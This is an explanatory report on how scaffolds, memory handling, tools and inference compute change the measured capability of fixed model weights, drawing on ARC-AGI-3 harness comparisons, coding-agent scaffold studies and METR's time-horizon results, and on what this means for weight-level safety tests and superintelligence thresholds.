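# How scaffolds, tools and inference compute raise AI capability beyond what tests of the model measure

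## What the weights are, what is added to them and what a test measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, which usually stay fixed while people use the model. But the model always runs inside other software, which determines what text goes in, how often the model runs, which outside programs it can call and how much computation goes into a task. Programmers can improve each of these long after training ends, so a safety test of the model in one set-up may understate what the same weights can do in another.

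Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Of the two, only further training changes the weights, so anyone asking what a tested model might later do has to distinguish between them.

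### From weights to text

A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward, and a weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, uses a vast body of text and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the weights, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. The finished model is a file of numbers and a description of how to combine them.

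*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, defines an AI model as trained parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers) and their architecture. It defines an AI system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, can greatly alter the output, but it is part of the system rather than the model because it contains no trained parameters. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that includes a chat interface, web access and several models.

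A file of numbers does nothing until a program runs it. To get text, the program cuts the prompt into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and feeds them through the network. One pass yields a score z(i) for every token i in the model's vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, commonly by the rule

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens j and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the choice favours the highest scores. It then draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The cycle continues until the network produces a marker for the end of the answer or the program reaches a limit on length.

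The network can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. The prompt, any documents and everything the model has produced so far must all fit together within this limit, called the context window. Text outside the window does not affect the next token. Because the weights are fixed, the model has no other record of what happened earlier in a task.

No test measures the weights alone. Engineers call a model "bare" when they run it in the simplest set-up that works, with a prompt, one answer, no tools and no memory beyond the context window. Even that set-up includes a particular wording of the prompt, a rule for picking tokens, a context limit and a stopping rule. Most tests also need code that finds the answer in the model's output. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, lists this code among an agent's non-weight parts, along with the system prompt and the code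 that handles tool calls. If the extraction code misses a correct answer because its format is unexpected, the model gets no credit for it.

Reasoning models make it even harder to separate the weights from what is added to them. Developers train these models to produce intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The weights store this learned behavior, but the maximum length of the chain is a setting outside them. Two "bare" tests of the same reasoning model can therefore differ widely in how much computation they allow.

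### One bug, from a single answer to an agent run

One example is a program that counts the days between two dates and gives the wrong answer whenever 29 February falls between them. In the simplest set-up, a programmer pastes the faulty function into a chat window and the model writes a corrected version, but nothing checks the result. If the mistake is in another file, the correction will probably fail however good the weights are, because that file's text was never in the context.

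Retrieval fetches documents from outside the weights and places them in the context. To supply the missing file, a program searches the project for passages that mention the function and copies them in ahead of the question. The model can then use code that was not in its training data.

A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or, for this bug, the project's own test suite. The model cannot run the tests itself, so it writes a structured line of text that names the program and its inputs. The surrounding software recognises the line, runs the program and adds the result to the context. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that the model only proposes an action, which the software must check and then either carry out or refuse. Sun and colleagues likewise say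 that the capacity to act belongs to the system, not the model.

The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that joins such calls into a run. For the date bug, it gives the model instructions, carries out the model's requests to read and edit files, runs the tests, returns the error messages and calls the model again, until the tests pass or the run hits a limit. When the record of the run nearly fills the context window, the scaffold may replace the older part with a summary (called compaction) or save notes to a file for later. Guo and colleagues count six jobs for a scaffold: presenting the environment to the model, choosing what enters the context, controlling the loop, turning output into actions, storing the state of the work, and checking it. Scaffolds can also call other models, supply prewritten documents on how to do particular jobs, and take votes among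 several answers, according to a study of agent performance by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues.

Not every such choice has a detectable effect. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, had a coding agent attempt 55 real bug reports in four rounds each. With both a stronger and a weaker model, they varied what the agent received in later rounds about its previous attempt: nothing, the previous patch, or the patch and the tests that still failed. They found no detectable effect of this feedback.

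Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. More of it allows a longer chain of thought, more rounds in the loop, or twenty separate attempts at the bug, from which the software keeps one that passes the tests. In that last case the test suite serves as a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right. An agent that calls the model forty times, with 10,000 tokens of context each time, feeds it 400,000 tokens, compared with perhaps a thousand for the pasted function.

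In practice these additions overlap, since a search engine is both a tool and a means of retrieval, and a scaffold that loops longer also uses more computation. None of them changes the model's weights.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting or scaffolding, changes the weights. If a developer trains a model further on a thousand repaired bugs, the result is a new model, and a test of the old one no longer covers it, even if the extra training costs very little. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the cost of the original training run. The paper groups fine-tuning with prompting and scaffolding as "post-training enhancements" because its subject is what can improve a system without repeating the expensive first stage. An assessment of what unchanged weights can do has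 to separate the enhancements that involve training from those that don't. Of the paper's examples, Toolformer was fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, while the step-by-step prompts and agent scaffolds required no training.

The same goes for methods that update the weights while the model is in use. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues separate these methods from extra inference compute and from rewriting the scaffold, because an auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed will catch an update made during use but miss a new scaffold.

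### Capability as a function of four things

Several research groups have found it useful to write the model and its surroundings as separate terms. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, treat a scaffold A as any procedure that can call a model M, and write the combination as A[M]. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write a system as a pair of frozen weights and changeable scaffold. Thinking about tests calls for a slightly finer split. Let

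C(w, s, t, b)

be the average score on a given set of tasks when the weights w run in a scaffold s, with tools t and a budget b of inference compute. The average covers repeated runs as well as different tasks, because the choice of tokens is partly random. The scaffold term s takes in the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the handling of the context. The term t takes in any documents open to retrieval, and b may count tokens, money or time. Fine-tuning replaces w with new weights w′. Everything else that happened to the date bug changed s, t or b.

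A scaffold's effect on C depends on the model, so C is not a sum of points for the weights and points for the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues compared results for 18 models, many of them under more than one scaffold, and found cases in which the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A gain measured with one model therefore gives only a rough idea of the gain with the next. The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues used a general-purpose scaffold that already had tools, and they point out that many of the scaffolds would have looked far more impressive against a baseline without tool calls. Any figure for what a scaffold adds is a difference between two settings and means little unless both are known.

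Gai and colleagues give an artificial case in which mathematics shows how much the capability of the same weights can differ between two settings. Given two points on a map of linked points, their model can only report whether a direct link runs from the first to the second. A simple scaffold keeps a list of the points reached so far and queries the model about the links leading out of each, which establishes whether any route joins two distant points. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds (NL ⊄ TC⁰), a neural network of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot answer that question in a single pass for every possible map. Adding a short chain of thought does not make it possible either.

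The example proves that a loop around a model can compute things that the model alone cannot, but it is less clear how much this should reassure or worry us. A programmer wrote the search as ordinary code, and the model contributes only lookups. The right procedure for route-finding has been in textbooks for decades, but nobody has such a procedure for open research problems, and only experiments can settle how much a scaffold can add there.

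A weight-level test is one whose verdict attaches to w. It can take two forms. An evaluator may run the model at a minimal setting (s₀, t₀, b₀), with one prompt, one answer, no tools and a small allowance of tokens, and compare the score with a threshold T. Or a regulator may leave the model switched off and look only at its training, usually at the number of arithmetic operations that went into it. That number is the same whatever anyone later builds around the weights. For the form that runs the model, the question is whether there is a deployed setting (s₁, t₁, b₁) such that

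C(w, s₀, t₀, b₀) < T ≤ C(w, s₁, t₁, b₁).

If a model that falls below a threshold in a test can cross it in another setting, the test result holds for the setting tested but not for the system people use. This plainly happens with modest thresholds. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers badly will pass an arithmetic test once it can call a calculator. Not all developers rely on tests of the bare model. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, current safety frameworks already require good scaffolding in evaluations, but they tie re-assessment to training events, so changes to a scaffold between assessments go unexamined.

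### Superintelligence as the threshold

Superintelligence is the threshold at issue in the current debate and in the bills that would ban the technology. One widely used definition, from the introduction to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The CBS News article *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* used the same definition in September 2026 to explain the term to general readers.

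The definition doesn't mention weights, scaffolds or tests. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor whom CBS News interviewed, said that a "massive cluster of AIs" that was together smarter than all of humanity would certainly count. Such a cluster consists of running models and the software that connects them, so on his reading the threshold applies to C with all four of its terms, not to w alone. The definition also doesn't specify what tools the humans in the comparison may use. A mathematician with a computer is harder to outperform than one with a pencil, and a fair comparison would presumably let both sides use their tools.

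The definition's breadth matters more for what scaffolds and tools could achieve. "Essentially all cognitive tasks" rules out a single average score, because a large lead in programming could then offset failure elsewhere. For nearly every kind of task k, the system's score C(k) must clearly exceed the best human's score T(k). Bengio and colleagues describe the systems of 2025 as "jagged", able to answer graduate-level science questions but still liable to fail at some basic tasks. Even if a scaffold doubled such a system's output of working code, the system would not meet the definition while it still trailed people at, say, running a project over many days.

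## Memory between steps: the same model's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Success in a task of several hundred steps depends on which parts of its earlier work the model can still read. The scaffold controls this each time it assembles the model's next input. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, changing how the scaffold handled memory raised the best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### What a scaffold keeps between moves

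Each move in such a game is one round of the scaffold's loop. The model receives a short instruction, a record of play so far and the current board. It writes private reasoning, then a visible reply that names a move, and the scaffold passes that move to the game. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the manual for the software that runs these tests, allows the reply to be plain text or a structured line containing exactly one move.

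The scaffold can discard or keep the model's private reasoning, which is usually the longest thing the model has written. If the scaffold discards it, the model can see that it moved left on turn 12 but not why, and has to work out the rules of the game again before turn 13. If the scaffold keeps it, the model continues from its last conclusion. Outsiders cannot read Astra's private reasoning, so a scaffold can keep it only through a feature of OpenAI's API, the interface other software uses to call the model.

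A model that loses its reasoning between turns can still leave itself notes in the visible reply. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the games, tells every model in its instructions, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand. One note in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Notes take up little room, but the model has to guess what it will need later.

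The record of past moves and boards also grows until it no longer fits. ARC Prize's set-up truncated it, deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 64 × 64 cells and takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 boards fit. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of one game, so a model playing at the same pace would lose the start of the level before reaching the end.

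Compaction also loses some detail, but the summary can preserve a rule that the model discovered on the first level until the last level. Compaction frees space in the context window too, which helps a little because models perform slightly worse when the window is nearly full.

Some scaffolds keep the full history outside the context. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a scaffold that appends every observation, action and outcome to a log file, which the model searches with code when it needs something. The paper reports that this still worked with logs of more than 100,000 lines. Nothing is lost this way, but the model needs tools to read the log.

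### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as a test of how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. Each board is a grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based and use no words or numbers. Each has several levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely.

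The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical person who finished a level on first sight needed h moves, and the model needed a, then the model earns

S = (h/a)²

for that level, up to a ceiling slightly above 1. It earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person therefore gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves. The score for a game is an average over its levels in which later levels weigh more: in a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the fifth for 5/15. The overall result is the average over all games.

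The score is thus not the share of games solved. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and completing no levels in others. An average person would score below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

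ARC Prize divided the games into 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 private games for a competition. Anyone can run a system on the public games, but the official scores come from the semi-private set. The same model can score quite differently on the public and semi-private sets.

### Two settings and a tripled score

When ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled the company because the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and truncated the record.

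OpenAI connected GPT-5.6 Sol to the games through its newer API, with retained reasoning and compaction enabled, as they already were in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

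The fall in tokens helps explain the rise in the score. When the model kept its earlier reasoning, it thought less before each move because it didn't have to reinterpret the game, and it followed a plan for longer. A larger budget can't explain the higher score, because the better run used less computation.

OpenAI ran this comparison on public games and sells the API that scored higher. The headline figures also combine the two settings. But the result exposes a weakness in an earlier attempt to explain why models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare each model's recorded reasoning with a written strategy for the game. This can show that a model lost track of a rule, but it can't easily show whether the model forgot the rule or the scaffold deleted it.

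### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran its own comparison when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer built for the model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it replies.

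| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

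With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Even the most expensive run in the adapter cost less than the cheapest run in the Standard harness. Across the public and semi-private games, ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. On these, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter, and its runs were about 3.7 times faster overall.

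The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, is between a run at maximum effort and one at high effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to 80 points at low. Extra reasoning seems to have made up for part of the lost memory, presumably because a model that reasons more can reconstruct more of the game from its notes. In the adapter there was little to make up for, and effort changed the score by only about three points. Each score comes from a single run, since ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so the differences within the adapter column may be noise, as may the odd result that "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness. A gap of 36 points or more at every setting is much harder to explain by chance.

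The table doesn't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. But if the model in the bottom row, set to "none", writes no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, and the gain of more than 60 points must have come from how it managed the rest of the conversation.

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

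Better weights mattered at least as much as better memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by another 37 points.

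Memory probably matters more in games with hidden rules than in most tasks. In the bug-fixing experiment described earlier, changing what the agent received about its previous attempt made no detectable difference. In programming, the files hold most of what an agent needs to know, and it can reread them. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules a player has worked out do not appear on the board, so a model that loses its record has to work them out again. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and it does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

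Other leading models have since scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026 include scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while several smaller models scored below 6%. The list has only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so it can't show how much of a score depends on the harness.

### Scaffolds from outside the developers

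Astra's adapter came from the company that trained the model. Whether outsiders can get similar gains matters even more for a pre-deployment test, because a developer cannot try every scaffold that other people will write.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a verified score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize tested it only at high effort because time was short. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model finished every level when it ran in the Strands toolkit. The scaffold wrote the current board to one file and the history to another. The model searched the history, wrote and ran short programs, and saved a list of moves for the scaffold to carry out.

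The 30.16% and 99.95% scores almost certainly come from different games, although Strands presents the difference between them as a measure of what the model lacks without a harness. Its post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on another ARC-AGI-3 system, confirms that the semi-private games are not open to general use. Strands makes the toolkit it tested, and no outside group appears to have confirmed the 99.95% score, although the code is public. That code loads a set of tools from PRO-LONG, whose makers had developed their method partly on ARC-AGI-3, so the description of the toolkit as the one developers use every day needs qualifying.

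NVIDIA reports that Opus 5 scored 100% in its own agent system, AVO, completing all 183 public levels in 6,624 moves. AVO has a lasting memory of earlier work and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. NVIDIA states that this is not a result on the semi-private or private games. It also warns against attributing the rise from 30% to 100% to AVO, since the reasoning setting and the evaluation also differed. In AVO's favour, NVIDIA first used the system to speed up programs for graphics chips and then connected the same agent to the games.

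A perfect score on the public games can mean very little. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tried these scaffolds on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model could play the first game with the right scaffold, but the scaffold's benefit did not carry over to the other game.

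It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The public games are materially easier according to the April version of the paper, but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. If the policy is right, the results with Opus 5 are more impressive than they look. Running one of these scaffolds on the semi-private games, at high effort, would show how much of the 70-point difference comes from the scaffold. For now, Astra's pair of scores is much better evidence, because one organisation produced both on the same games.

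### Added memory or restored memory

OpenAI's account of its July experiment suggests that the adapter removed a handicap imposed by the Standard harness rather than adding to the model's capability. In both training and deployment, OpenAI's models think in private messages that remain part of the conversation, and they continue from a summary when the conversation grows too long. The Standard harness deletes those messages, which takes away something the model learned to rely on.

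There are good reasons to accept this. When a model produces one long text, its earlier words stay in the context until the window is full, so a scaffold that deletes the reasoning between moves is intervening. The people who set the human baseline also kept their thoughts from one move to the next. And the settings were not specific to one benchmark. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allowed general API settings that every customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

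ARC Prize stands by its Standard harness and says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same plain interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

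The objection fits retained reasoning better than compaction. Retaining the reasoning restores text that the model had already written. Compaction lets work continue after the context window has filled up, which no set of weights can do without some software around it, even if training has taught the model to use the summary well. A feature that counts as an addition to one generation of weights may also become part of the normal working conditions of the next. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that step-by-step reasoning began as something outsiders added to GPT-3, before OpenAI built it into o1, and predicts that the best general ideas about scaffolds will be built into models too.

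At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The games, weights and effort setting were the same in both cases, and neither harness provided outside tools. With a threshold anywhere between those scores, a test would have placed the same weights below it when run with the Standard harness and above it when run with the Provider Adapter.

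If the Standard harness handicapped Astra, then 62.7% was a poor measure of what the weights could do, and the higher figure is closer. The remedy would be to run every test with the memory features that the developer trained the model to use. This seems manageable because those features exist before the test begins, but the tester has to know about them and get them to work. Chollet said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had long discussions about how best to test OpenAI's models, especially about compaction. ARC Prize's official score for GPT-5.6 Sol still came from a set-up without compaction. A regulator with less experience of the benchmark could easily make the same error, and a developer that wanted a low score would have no reason to correct it.

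If the two harnesses instead measure different things, the Standard score was accurate for a model that has to manage its own notes. A law could use that score to compare developers on equal terms, but not as an upper limit on the capability customers would have, since they can switch on the other memory features through the same API. A rule that sets a capability threshold would have to name the harness, and a rule about deployed systems would naturally name the adapter or something stronger.

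On either reading, Astra is not an example of a model gaining capabilities after its test. OpenAI's products already used retained reasoning and compaction, and ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. The Opus 5 results are closer to an example, because people outside Anthropic built the scaffolds around a finished model. The size of the gain remains uncertain until someone runs those scaffolds on the semi-private games.

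## Agent scaffolds compared with the model held fixed

Besides managing memory, a scaffold determines how the model chooses its next action and whether anything checks the result. Researchers have run the same models in different scaffolds on programming, research and office tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from less than one percentage point to 44, and reached about 82 with models small enough to run on a home computer. The gap tends to be large when one scaffold suits the model badly and small when all of them are competent.

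### Four ways to organise an agent's work

Most agent scaffolds are based on ReAct, a loop that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. At each step, the context contains the task, a description of the tools and a record of the actions and results so far. The model writes some reasoning and one action. The scaffold adds the action and its result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or the run hits a limit. The agent that repaired the date bug earlier worked this way. Versions of the loop differ mainly in their tools. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold only lets the model type commands, while OpenCode adds separate tools for reading, editing and searching files.

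A ReAct agent relies only on the model's judgment to decide when to stop exploring or change course. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two opposite failures on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch and can experiment with a working copy of it. On one task, the agent tried the copy 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. On another, it tried the copy three times before it started writing, and its version passed 62%. With a fuller scaffold, the agent tried the copies 43 and 45 times on these tasks, and its versions passed 68% and 75% of the tests, respectively.

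A planner-executor scaffold separates planning from action. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a version in which the model writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan in a new prompt and carries it out with tools. The executor starts with a short, clean context, but the planner can't check anything while it plans. With the date bug, it would have to guess where the fault lies before opening a file. Starace expected this design to do best on questions that came with documents to read, but the results did not support this. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, did especially badly with this scaffold. It answered 22.6% of the easier questions correctly, about 23 percentage points less than with its best scaffold.

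Agents can also follow a plan too closely. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, saw this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. Claude Code runs a simple loop but prompts the model to keep a to-do list. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

METR's own Triframe makes many more model calls for each action. One copy of the model first suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. For the date bug, the proposals might include editing the function at once or first running the tests to see which dates fail. This gives the model a chance to reject a poor action before it does any damage. But all the copies have the same weights, so they may all make the same mistake about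 where the bug is, leaving no better proposal to choose.

Starace also tested Planner-Actor-Rater, a scaffold less closely related to Triframe. A planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts with tools, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for changes. The rater judges work the actor has already done, whereas Triframe's raters compare possible actions before one is taken.

In a fixed pipeline, the model doesn't choose the steps. Agentless, a pipeline for repairing software, finds the faulty code, generates a correction and tests it. The model supplies the output of each stage, but it can't run commands or decide to look elsewhere. If the first stage picks the wrong file for the date bug, the later stages will correct the wrong code. The advantage of Agentless is that it makes fewer model calls. When Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) compared six scaffolds in *Pairing Matters*, a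 typical Agentless run took four calls, against 20 to 169 in the others.

### Gaps of 28 and 44 points

Zhao and colleagues gave three small coding models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each model attempted every task once in each scaffold. OpenHands and SWE-agent are also versions of the ReAct loop. AutoCodeRover is between a loop and a pipeline because the model chooses what to search for, but the scaffold controls when to move from searching to repair.

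| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |

The widest gap, 44 tasks, is between OpenHands and AutoCodeRover with Qwen3-Coder-Next. It overstates the difference between the two designs, because Zhao and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover without its regression tests. They also limited Agentless, which normally tests its corrections, to a single untested correction. Among the four loops alone, the widest gap is still 41 tasks with Qwen and 32 with Devstral, but only 9 with GLM.

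SWE-agent tied for first place when used with GLM but came fifth with Qwen, so the scaffold alone does not explain the weak result. In 95% of its failed runs in SWE-agent, Qwen stalled, repeated useless actions or used up its budget. It solved more bugs in Agentless, a four-call pipeline, than in SWE-agent, where a typical run took 169 calls. The most likely explanation is that Qwen and SWE-agent's interface are a poor match, since Qwen did best in OpenHands, which organises the work in much the same way. The scaffolds also had different time and step limits, which may account for part of the gap.

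Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and registered his predictions before collecting the data. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, when Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. These figures leave out runs that hit a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points.

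ReAct also had different tools in this study. It had no text editor, and instead of a search function it had a web browser that the model had to operate step by step. The 28 points therefore reflect both the loop and the tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and the planner-executor had identical tools, and across both levels of difficulty Opus gained about as much over ReAct with one as with the other. The tools may explain most of that gain, but so may planning, which both scaffolds include. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that reasons before it acts may gain less from a separate planning step.

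The structured scaffolds did change how the models worked. On the harder questions, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for the planner-executor. After a tool-call error, ReAct agents reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for the planner-executor. But the benefit varied widely between models. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with the planner-executor, scoring 86%.

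The effect of the scaffold also varies in office work. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in four scaffolds on 67 tasks, such as comparing contracts or preparing spreadsheets from documents in several languages. Scripts check the finished files and score each task from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, a spread of 0.225. GLM-5.1 stayed between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four. Each figure is the average from the best of three runs, so it somewhat overstates how well an ordinary run does. Using the best of three attempts at each task instead narrowed the spread for Opus 4.8 to 0.141, so inconsistency explains part of its lower scores in the weaker scaffolds.

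### METR's null result

The strongest evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little comes from METR. Many people had doubted its measurements because it used plain ReAct and Triframe, while Anthropic and OpenAI had put much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR reported a direct comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates this from more than a hundred software tasks. To see how far chance could explain a difference between scaffolds, METR used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from its results and comparing the two scaffolds' horizons in each sample. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code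 beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in most samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR looked for faults that might have held the commercial scaffolds back. It read the transcripts of tasks on which they did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimated horizon barely changed. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

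The result has limits, most of which METR points out. Programmers usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex and correct them as they go, but METR's tasks have no human user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was there to respond. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 intended for that scaffold. It doubts that this version would more than double the horizon, but a smaller increase could still be sizeable. The scaffolds may also differ in performance by too little for METR's test to detect.

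Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. This makes the null result more informative about capability tests. Two companies with a strong incentive to improve their scaffolds did not get detectably more out of their models on these tasks than METR did with general scaffolds that nobody had tuned to either model family.

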